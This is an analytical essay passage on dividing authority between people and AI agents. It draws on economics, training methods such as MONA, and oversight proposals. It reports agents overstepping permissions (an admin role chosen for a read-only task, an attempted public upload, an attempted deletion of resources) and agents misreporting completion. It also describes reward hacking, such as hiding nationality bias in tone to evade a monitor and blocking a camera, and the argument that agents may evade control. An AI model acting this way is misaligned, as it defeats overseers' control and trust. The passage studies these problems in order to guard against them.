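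Agents also make choices easier to reverse, which is a good reason to worry less. If agents could convert Bun in 11 days, the firm could perhaps have them rewrite its billing program and reports over a weekend. If changing the layout took 60 hours instead of 600, the firm would do it after all. But agents can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as which of a client's sites placed each past order, and they can't rewrite contracts or other companies' systems. No one seems to have measured how often agents' choices become hard to reverse in this way, so the size of the problem is largely a guess.

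### Whoever knows more decides

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their main model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that an uninformed person would choose none rather than pick at random. Both parties investigate, and the superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, while the subordinate has probability e.

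A superior who learns the facts picks the best project for herself. One who doesn't should accept an informed subordinate's proposal, because the model assumes that it is at least no worse for her than doing nothing. The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails with probability

(1 − E) × e

If the superior knows enough to choose in 20% of cases (E = 0.2) and the subordinate does in 90% (e = 0.9), the subordinate's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, even though the superior always keeps the formal right to decide. The superior makes her own choice in 20% of cases, and in the other 8% neither of them knows enough to act.

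How much she loses depends on how closely their preferences agree. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of that value she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the effort of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With the same E and e, this is about 0.85B if α is 0.9, but only 0.56B if α is 0.5. So a superior can lose most of her real authority and still do well, as long as the subordinate wants roughly what she wants.

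The formula also gives the value of paying more attention, which is (1 − αe)B per unit for a small increase in E. If α is 0.9 and the subordinate's chance of being informed rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that value falls from 0.55B to 0.19B. A superior who budgets her time sensibly will therefore investigate less as her subordinate gets better, so control can shift without anyone being lazy or careless. But α is hard to know without investigating, so a supervisor who looks less often also finds out later if the agent's choices have stopped suiting her.

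Two extensions of the model closely fit the situation of a person with a queue of AI agents. A superior with more subordinates investigates each one less, and a superior with less time to decide is more likely to approve without checking.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates put in less effort when they expect their superior to overrule them. Superiors therefore have a reason to show restraint, and the model even implies that a firm should overload its managers somewhat so that they can't interfere too much. But an AI agent probably doesn't search less thoroughly when its supervisor might reject its plan. If so, the supervisor can review the plan as closely as time allows without weakening the search.

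An uninformed superior can also use her formal right. If she knows that some harmful option exists, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies checkable evidence that rules it out. For example, the head of operations could ask the agent to show her an order in the new layout that goes to one site while its invoice goes to another. She could ask this without knowing about databases, but she would have to think of the question.

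*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to companies that take advice from commercial AI models. A model that chooses which options to present, and how to describe the trade-offs, can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on every decision. The company that trained the model also has some of that authority, because customers can change the instructions and the workflow but not the values the model learned in training.

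Park tested this with 20 scenarios, each with two options, and gave models legitimate reasons to change their recommendation. Meta's Llama was much less able to do so after alignment training, which is meant to make a model safe and honest. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Some rigidity is desirable, since several scenarios concerned honesty or physical safety, and few firms would want an adviser they could talk out of either. But training also changed which stakeholders a model put first, and a customer might reasonably disagree with the new priorities. A firm that trains and runs its own model avoids this constraint, but Park's results don't cover that case.

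### Habit and lost skill

A supervisor can also become less likely to be informed over time. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, wrote in 1938 that people in organisations have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they follow without question. Walsh and Brady (2019) write in *Chester Barnard revisited* that Barnard needed the idea to explain how most organisations manage to coordinate their work even though, as he had observed, people disobey orders surprisingly often and an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it.

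Tomašev and colleagues apply the zone to AI agents, which comply with any request that doesn't violate their safety training or instructions. When agents delegate to one another in a chain, a small misunderstanding can pass down it without any of them questioning it. An agent may also be reluctant to challenge its supervisor. If the head of operations says "keep the old structure", the agent may copy the single address column, even if it could have explained the drawback.

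Supervisors seem to develop an indifference to agents' proposals similar to the one Barnard described in subordinates. People who accept 97% of permission requests and then click "don't ask again" are treating a wide range of an agent's proposals as not worth considering.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to people who supervise agents. These supervisors look for evidence less often and lose some of the knowledge they need to notice mistakes, which beginners may never acquire. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, if E drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while e stays at 0.9, the agent's proposal prevails 81% of the time instead of 72%.

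Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If a tired supervisor approves a fluent, simplified plan without studying it, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without anyone intending it if the data doesn't show which approvals were careful.

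Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to get used to them. This explains why supervising agents may be harder, but it doesn't establish that supervisors' skills decline over the years. Much of the evidence comes from older forms of automation, people's own reports and studies of tasks such as essay writing, so the training loop is a plausible hypothesis that still needs to be tested.

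Which skills people lose also matters. A programmer loses little by forgetting the exact wording of a command, but one who no longer knows that billing and deliveries both read the address column can't see what is wrong with the plan. A working knowledge may be enough, as the results for Claude Code users suggested, but people have usually acquired even that by doing the kind of work that firms now delegate.

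### Taking more authority than the task needs

An agent can also settle a strategic matter by changing its own limits. In an example Anthropic gives from inside the company, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the company's cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it.

The instruction already included the strategic decision that the recipient could look at bills and do nothing else, which left only the tactical choice of a role. But the broad role would have overridden that decision by letting the recipient do anything, and such permissions tend to stay in place after people have forgotten why they exist. Claude's reason isn't known. A broad role is an easy way to make a task succeed because it includes whatever access the task turns out to need, and it would pass an ordinary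 test of whether the recipient can see the bills.

The same check stopped two other actions. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another long session, it tried to shut down processes and delete resources, which would have destroyed AI training in progress on hundreds of processors. In 2026, AI companies disclosed other cases of agents going beyond what anyone had authorised.

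Anthropic picked these three examples to illustrate a product that works, so they don't show how often agents overreach or how often the check misses it. They suggest that this problem is easier to contain than the others. A program outside the agent can compare the access someone requested with the access a role would grant, and refuse any access beyond the request. A program can't make a similar comparison for the address column, because nobody gave an instruction about addresses.

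### Responsibility among many agents

People increasingly give large jobs to teams of agents, and a team can settle a question that none of its members considered. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

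The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals. The agents therefore had to make a strategic decision about how many deaths to accept for how much money.

In each team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmer agents did one part each. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, which meant 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28 on this test. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. Dividing the work among agents changed the program's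 policy on patients' lives, even though the instructions and model were the same.

The researchers suspected "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did less of all three. Across the models, these behaviours statistically explained most of the gap. The researchers then tried changing the team:

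| Compared with the original team | Increase in cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (possibly chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider safety. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

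Late in life, Barnard came to think his book had put authority and responsibility in the wrong order. Walsh and Brady quote him saying that an organisation has to delegate responsibility, and that "authority comes second". The safety lead fits that view rather well. Barnard used "responsibility" to mean a moral commitment, which an AI agent may be unable to make, but assigning the agent responsibility still changed what it did.

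The experiment gives good evidence that teams can behave less safely than single agents, and that a safety lead often helps, but weaker evidence about why. The model that read the transcripts knew how each program had performed, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models, all of which were Anthropic's. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that task, at 3 points.

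Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that agents that stay within their assigned part are following their instructions. Training that corrects the Claude that did too much by choosing an administrator role could worsen the opposite fault, seen in the programmers who ignored a failing program, and vice versa.

### Competition

A firm could, in principle, solve each of these problems by paying more attention, but it may then fall too far behind its competitors. If a firm's agents wait for a person 80% of the time, as in Anthropic's interactive sessions, a rival that never made its agents wait could get up to five times as much work from each one. The real advantage would be smaller, because a firm can run more agents while some of them wait. If the rival's mistakes take years to appear, it may have won the customers by then.

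Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to whole societies in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. As Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI systems become better than human experts in one area after another, without any sudden seizure of power. People lose their roles as workers and economic decision-makers. AI-generated material increasingly shapes culture, and states run by AI become effective but stop depending on their citizens' participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change becomes practically irreversible.

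The main objection comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners stay in charge. People would still own the capital and receive its income, and the few dozen people who lead the major states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. Power might become alarmingly concentrated, but some humans would still hold it. On this view, a scenario in which everyone loses control is convincing only if the AI systems are at least somewhat misaligned. The author guesses that loss-of-control scenarios without misalignment are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Handing decisions to a well-aligned and more competent AI could also be good.

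The same notes give a stronger version of the argument they criticise. Suppose there are 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models. Slightly misaligned systems give their users an advantage, and people gradually adopt beliefs that justify using them. The people who refuse end up with a smaller share of resources and influence. This happens without anyone seeking power or taking a single step that looks like a decision to give it up.

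One proposed safeguard is to give every person an AI representative. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and governments would have representatives too, and would probably spend far more on computing power for them.

Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse the decline, such as protest, political conflict and people changing their minds. Financial history offers some support for this objection, since regulators were working on new trading pauses within weeks of the Flash Crash. But that crash was over in minutes and everyone could see it, whereas a firm that slowly loses the ability to question its software has no single event that makes the damage obvious.

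The available evidence is not enough to settle a forecast about whole societies. The pressure on a single firm is easier to believe in, because it requires only that careful review takes time and that its benefits come late.

### Why boards can still direct managers

Knowing more is not enough to take over strategy. Company boards have kept control even though directors meet a few times a year and the chief executive knows far more than they do about almost everything the company does. Aghion and Tirole observe that top executives may dominate a board, and often rubber-stamp the proposals of their own divisions. Yet companies do reject mergers and replace chief executives, and a manager who expects to justify a decision may make a different one.

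Aghion and Tirole also report that companies traditionally keep decisions about long-term investment, advertising and union negotiations at headquarters, while divisions usually decide on manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment. Headquarters keeps the decisions that could hurt other divisions or a division's future managers. This is close to matching oversight to the decision horizon, and it would have covered the database layout. The economists regard their evidence as fairly casual, but it suggests that organisations can divide decisions by their consequences and maintain that division for a long time.

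Reserving decisions may even work better with agents than with managers. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every action, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and refuses or refers the matter upwards outside it. When the agent is unsure whether an action complies with the rules, it needs a higher probability of compliance for a more serious action. A firm could require 90% for creating a file and 99.9% for deleting customer records, and enforce part of this by withholding the password. But somebody has to rate how serious the actions are, and a program that rates them one at a time would again miss the address column.

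Audit should also carry over. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would tolerate. A firm can also rerun an agent from the same starting point with one instruction changed, which no auditor can do with a chief executive. But the agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and there is far more to read. The records are also useful only if the firm still employs someone who can interpret them, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors in it.

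Incentives that work on human subordinates transfer badly to AI agents. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a large enough bonus makes a subordinate recommend the superior's preferred project. An AI agent has no salary. The nearest equivalent is the reward it received in training, which the company that built the model controlled. A customer can write better instructions, but these inform the agent without giving it a stake in the result.

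A firm can dismiss an agent in seconds, without severance pay or argument, but dismissal has little of its usual effect. The threat of losing the job gives a manager a reason to plan carefully, and there is little reason to think it does the same for an agent designing a database. If the replacement runs on the same model, it may well make the same choices. A model from another company may make better ones, but it will inherit the existing database. If that database has room for only one address per client, the new agent will have to deal with that limit when it adds a client with two sites.

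## Can an agent be trained not to plan beyond what people approve?

The company that trains a model chooses what to reward and how far back to credit earlier actions for each reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for every reward that follows it. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step because of what doing so makes possible later, even if the step looks harmless to the supervisor.

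"Reward hacking" means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that need several. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because there are more combinations of steps to examine, and because an early step can interfere with the checks on later ones. The paper proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes the incentive for multi-step hacks without anyone having to detect them.

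### Two training objectives

Let r₀ be the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. MONA trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A₀

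A₀ is the approval, the supervisor's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The supervisor scores the agent for the developer during training, and may be another AI model. Later rewards don't appear in the formula, so a later success can't reinforce an earlier action. In practice, the developer cuts each attempt into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on every step as if it were a complete task.

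Suppose a developer trains an agent on database migrations in two steps. The agent first writes the tests that will decide whether the migration worked, and then carries out the migration. The supervisor scores the tests from 0 to 1, and the migration earns the share of the tests it passes. With invented numbers and γ = 1:

| First step | Supervisor's score for the tests | Reward for the migration | Total |
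| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and teaches the agent to write easy tests. MONA compares only the first step's scores, 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.7 for easy ones, so it teaches the agent to write thorough tests. For the second step, it teaches the agent to pass as many of those tests as it can. If the supervisor couldn't tell the two kinds of test apart and gave both 0.8, MONA would give the agent no reason to choose either, while ordinary training would still teach it to write easy ones. But if the supervisor scored the easy tests higher because they looked tidier, MONA would teach the agent to write those.

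An agent trained with MONA can still work through thousands of steps, and it can still plan, because its language model has learned a good deal about planning from human writing. MONA only stops training from rewarding plans whose purpose the supervisor can't see.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the two that involved language models, they used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training. In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent wrote the same test ten times for a sorting problem, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test.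 The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

In the second experiment, the agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities. It had learned to describe similar finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor almost never caught this. The MONA agent scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and swapping nationalities made little difference.

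In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained agent still hid the information in its tone. *MONA Three Month Later* speculates that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality. If so, a developer can't keep an agent's reasoning readable just by leaving monitors out of training.

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the round when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the DeepMind team released, that an agent given ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also worked on an agent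 that had started out blocking the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

The grid was simple enough for the researchers to test settings between the two methods, in which an action is credited with rewards from a limited number of later steps. The agent blocked the camera more often as that number grew. But when the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed credit from more steps to do the job well. Even with large errors, the agent did the job well without blocking the camera at some intermediate setting.

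These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces multi-step hacks in real products. The researchers designed the settings to make such hacks easy to find, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. They told the programming model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They also expected ordinary training to teach bidders in a series of auctions to collude, but the bidders never settled into colluding, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

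### Approval has to be a forecast

The approval has to depend on how good an action looks in advance, not on its actual outcome. It can draw on the agent's own explanation or on weeks of research by experts. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened after each action. They had a fixed model make the decision from the agent's summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to sway that model through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

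In the grid experiment, the researchers could calculate a perfect forecast, which no real supervisor has. Heath replaced it with simple statistical models that estimated whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the trick. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath also trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the trick back.

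There is still little independent evidence about MONA. Heath compares MONA with ordinary training using the released results rather than new full-length training runs. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) tests a different remedy and leaves to future work hacks that build up over several turns.

### What the method leaves open

MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This brought no advantage in the end, but only because the researchers also penalised long programs. They recommend making each step small enough for a supervisor to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. Deleting the old database takes one command, so no step size makes it safe.

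The agent also has an incentive to make each step look better than it is. A series of steps that each look good may still lead to a multi-step hack. A model could also pursue goals it picked up elsewhere in its training, even without any reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could mostly detect and fix, but they thought it could become necessary once people no longer could.

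For the database layout, MONA works only as well as the approver can forecast the layout's effects. Ordinary training that ends on Monday would reward storing a single address per customer, because every record loads correctly. An approver who knows billing could give that layout a low score, which would teach the agent about a problem that would otherwise appear only in spring. This may be MONA's most useful feature for decisions with long horizons, since an approver can forecast eight years ahead without a training run that lasts that long. But an approver who overlooks the problem could teach the agent to repeat the mistake for every firm that uses the model.

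### Bounded services and a proposed ban

Two older proposals would limit long-range planning more directly. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal and proposed a collection of AI services instead. According to *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent may pursue an open-ended goal indefinitely. A translation program is a service, and so is an agent that converts one table and then stops.

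Drexler later developed this into "open agencies", which combine human guidance with AI systems that plan and carry out the work. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in January, compares them to how institutions run large projects. Planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, and operational units carry out tasks with set scopes and budgets. Others monitor the work, and the plans change in response to the results.

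A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that a developer could put the same time and budget limits on a single agent. That seems right, and many of today's agents mix the two approaches, with one agent planning a long job and handing bounded pieces to others. Limits on each piece do little to control the overall plan, as with the team of programming agents whose program missed sepsis cases although each agent did its part. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, Drexler wrote that his model anticipates a world where dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily, and he didn't claim that services would keep agents from appearing.

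In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed a legal limit on agents that plan over long periods. They argue that these agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of a sufficiently capable one are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test could behave well until it is over. They conclude that governments should not permit developers to build such agents and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

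Since then, developers have built agents with longer time horizons, and no major government appears to have adopted the ban. Osogami of IBM Research later proposed, in *Position* (2025), regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously rather than the computing power used to train them.

A limit on long-range training and a limit on autonomous action would cover different systems. If a developer trains an agent on hour-long tasks and a customer leaves it running all weekend, a limit on autonomous action might cover it, but a limit on long-range training would miss it. Another agent might learn to trade over a simulated year and then run for only five minutes at a time. The training limit would cover that agent, but the limit on autonomous action might not. METR's time horizon can't be used to tell which limit covers an agent. A MONA agent, for example, could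 have a horizon of many hours even though its training never rewarded it for anything beyond the next step.

### Can people supply the foresight?

The main objection to all three approaches is that useful long tasks need long-range planning. Steven Byrnes developed this objection in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, written in 2023 about an earlier version of MONA's idea. In one of his examples, an AI designing an aircraft proposes emailing a supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This could be the right question, but a supervisor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. To train the agent well, the supervisor would have to pick that email out of a thousand equally plausible ones, which might mean redoing much of the project.

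Byrnes expects particular trouble with gathering information. If an agent asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the supervisor can't easily check whether it is unsure. Training would then reward requests that look informative to the supervisor, whether or not they help the agent. Byrnes thinks such a system might be too limited to do anything significant, but warns that this depends on his expectations about how future AI will learn and may not apply to language models.

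Farquhar and colleagues, however, prove a theorem implying that MONA can in principle produce agents that outperform their supervisors. It assumes that the approval A₀ equals the reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over after the action, so r₀ + A₀ is the value of taking that action and letting the expert finish. An agent that chooses the best action by this measure at every step does at least as well as the expert would. But this requires an accurate forecast of the expert's reward, and Byrnes argues that a supervisor who hasn't done the work can't make one.

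Some of the missing context is easy to provide. In the discussion of *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, one of the method's developers recommends showing the supervisor everything the agent has done so far and the immediate result of each action. If the supervisor mistakenly approves a click on "Menu" while the agent is booking a restaurant table, they can approve going back at the next step. The developer expects the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. A commenter adds that an agent can more easily win undeserved approval for the result of a weeks-long task than for a single step.

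An approved plan could supply more of the foresight. The agent would write the plan as one step, and the supervisor would approve it and then score later steps by how well they advance it. The supervisor would have to understand the aircraft design once, when reading the plan, instead of working out the purpose of every email. Careful plan review would then matter more, and people tend to trust plans that sound plausible. Long projects also produce surprises, so the agent would need approval for changes to the plan.

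How much a developer loses by using MONA also depends on how far they can trust the measured outcome. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably have kept it from learning that move, with no gain in safety, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. The same is true of a proof that a checker can verify. With the database layout, the real outcome arrives years after training ends, so a developer loses little by giving up outcome-based rewards.

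The difficult cases are tasks like running the simulated vending machine for a year. Profit is measurable within a training run, but it rewards withholding customers' refunds as readily as choosing good stock. MONA would remove the incentive for any scheme the supervisor doesn't understand, whether honest or dishonest. Nobody appears to have measured how much less useful work a capable agent would do on a long task as a result.

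## How should authority and review be arranged?

Training can make an agent seek approval, but a firm still has to decide whose approval the agent needs and for which decisions. People have proposed at least four rules, and each fails in some cases.

### Four rules for dividing decisions

The argument for leaving strategy to people and delegating lower-level decisions is that the people who will live with the results should choose the goals. Skill with databases can't settle whether a firm should keep customer data on its own servers, or how much disruption it should accept to save money. But this division fails when a choice about how to do the job outlasts the job itself, as the single address does.

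The Singapore Consensus divides decisions by risk and reversibility instead. People decide at set points and approve actions less often as an agent proves reliable. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want stricter limits on deleting a database or sending an email than on drafting an email. This focuses human attention on decisions where mistakes can't be repaired, whether those decisions are strategic or tactical. For example, it would stop the agent before Sunday's deletion.

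Small, reversible choices can still add up to something nobody wanted. Baum and colleagues imagine that the agent handling a research leader's correspondence spends a week declining meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a full slot, and the leader could undo it with an apology and a new date. No single refusal is risky enough to need approval. But most of them go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the leader considers supervising students a central duty.

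Showing that an agent is reliable also takes a lot of evidence. If an agent has made 300 similar deletions without harm, a supervisor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 would be harmful. An agent might make that many routine deletions in a week. But a firm chooses a customer database layout perhaps once in eight years, so the agent can't build up a record of making that choice.

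Another approach gives each decision to whoever judges it better, person or machine. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which an automatic check stopped far more of them than human testers did. Requiring human approval there would have let more of them through. But this approach requires a way to measure who judges better. Comparing people and agents at choosing layouts would take years of results, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that success is sometimes a matter of preference, as with a logo. An agent's own confidence is a poor substitute for measured performance, because current models can be overconfident when they are wrong.

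Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues took a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over more control to AI agents, and they find no clear benefit in handing over all of it. In 1980, for example, American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems.

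That rule is hard to dispute in extreme cases, but most decisions are far less extreme. The migration agent works within limits and has a supervisor, so the rule permits it but doesn't help with choosing the layout. Human control can also make things worse. At Knight Capital, people spread the fault by removing the working code from seven servers.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management research the idea that no single structure suits every organisation and that the right amount of oversight depends on the task. A firm can combine most of these rules by reserving decisions about purpose for people, making the agent stop before anything irreversible, and giving routine checks to whichever reviewer catches more errors. The address column would still get through unless the firm also asks how long a choice will last and who will build on it.

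### Writing down the intent and the limits

Baum and colleagues call their written statement a "normative agenda". It covers the purposes of the job, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh where the rules run out, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. For the migration, the head of operations might write:

- Purpose: billing and deliveries will run on this database for about ten years.
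- Boundaries: customer data stays on our servers, and you may not delete anything from the old database.
- Considerations: sales wants to win larger clients, and many of them have several sites.
- When to ask: before you settle anything that other programs will read, or if these instructions conflict.

The considerations guide the agent in cases that the rules don't foresee. In the correspondence example, the leader's agent normally declines unsolicited press requests. If a long-standing collaborator writes in as a journalist, the agent will turn them away if it knows only the rule, but may make an exception if it knows the reason for it. The line about larger clients doesn't mention addresses, but it gives the agent a reason to question whether one address is enough.

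The agent may not act on the hint. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build in "dynamic cognitive friction", so that an agent notices when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated runs. The firm could include a client with two sites in those runs and check whether the agent raises the problem.

Nobody writes a complete agenda at the first attempt. The research leader may have left out that students come first, and might notice the omission only after looking at a week of refusals together. Baum and colleagues therefore propose reviews at several intervals. The supervisor reviews during a session when the agent flags an action, at the end of each stretch of work, later to look for patterns across many stretches, and after a change in the supervisor's own job. Each revision has to reach the agent before the next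 stretch starts, or the supervisor will be reviewing work done under the old instructions.

Baum and colleagues concede that these arrangements can create an illusion of control. A firm can keep an agenda, full logs and a calendar of reviews without ever changing a decision because of them. An agenda that has stayed the same for a year is probably a bad sign. Baum and colleagues say a firm should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't make the agent's work reviewable.

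### Approvals, expiry dates and automatic checks

The firm could have the agent propose two or three layouts and explain what each would make difficult later, then show them to the people who will build on the result. Asking a reviewer whether a plan looks right isn't enough, because people tend to trust plans that sound plausible.

Those people also have to feel able to object. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation to describe a gap in rank or experience wide enough to stop a junior person from speaking up. Such a gap could keep a billing clerk from questioning a fluent plan full of database terms.

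Permissions should expire. The head of operations clicked "always allow deletions" during Friday's test, and if that permission had lapsed that night, it would have done no harm on Sunday. Citigroup's looser trading threshold of March 2020 would have needed a new decision that June if staff had set it to expire after three months. But a permission that lapses in the middle of a job can strand the agent, so it should end at a point where work can safely stop. If permissions lapse every day, people will renew them without reading. A change of model is a good reason to end a permission early, because people granted it based on the old model's performance.

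The person approving an irreversible action needs independent evidence, not just the agent's word that it has finished. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some reported a task as complete when the system showed it wasn't.

At least on present evidence, an automatic check should handle routine commands, along with fixed limits like those in trading. Ideally, the check should run on a different model so that it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. A person still has to sample the commands it approves, because otherwise nobody would notice if the check got worse.

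### Coming back to finished work

A supervisor who returns on Monday to thirty hours of an agent's work needs to understand it in far less time. The few choices that mattered are hard to find in the full log, and the agent's summary may omit them. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, describe a tool they built for researchers who leave an agent working on a scientific question and return to a large set of results.

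Atlas draws the run as a tree, with the research goal at its root and each turn of the agent's work as a node. The branches include directions the agent postponed or ruled out, with its recorded reasons for ruling them out. The papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings appear in six other views, such as a table and a timeline, and the researcher can trace each item back to the decision that produced it.

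To test the tool, Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers submit two questions each. An agent worked on each question for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items. Each researcher then had 20 minutes per run, or about seven seconds per item, to review one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer.

| Median rating | Atlas | Chat and files |
| --- | --- | --- |
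| Understanding what the agent decided and why | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of what the agent produced | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload, from 0 to 20 (lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

The chat log contained the same abandoned directions as the tree, but participants often couldn't find them in the log. Six participants later used Atlas for about a week. One of them had thought from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to get the dataset it needed.

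These results are promising, but they are people's opinions of a tool. As Suh and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't establish that anyone checks work more accurately with it. A clear diagram might even make people more confident in a bad run. Researchers could plant errors in some runs, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many of them reviewers catch with each tool.

Atlas also shows only the alternatives the agent recorded. If the migration agent copied the single address column without considering other options, the tree would have no branch at that point.

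### The migration, decision by decision

For the database, the arrangement might look like this:

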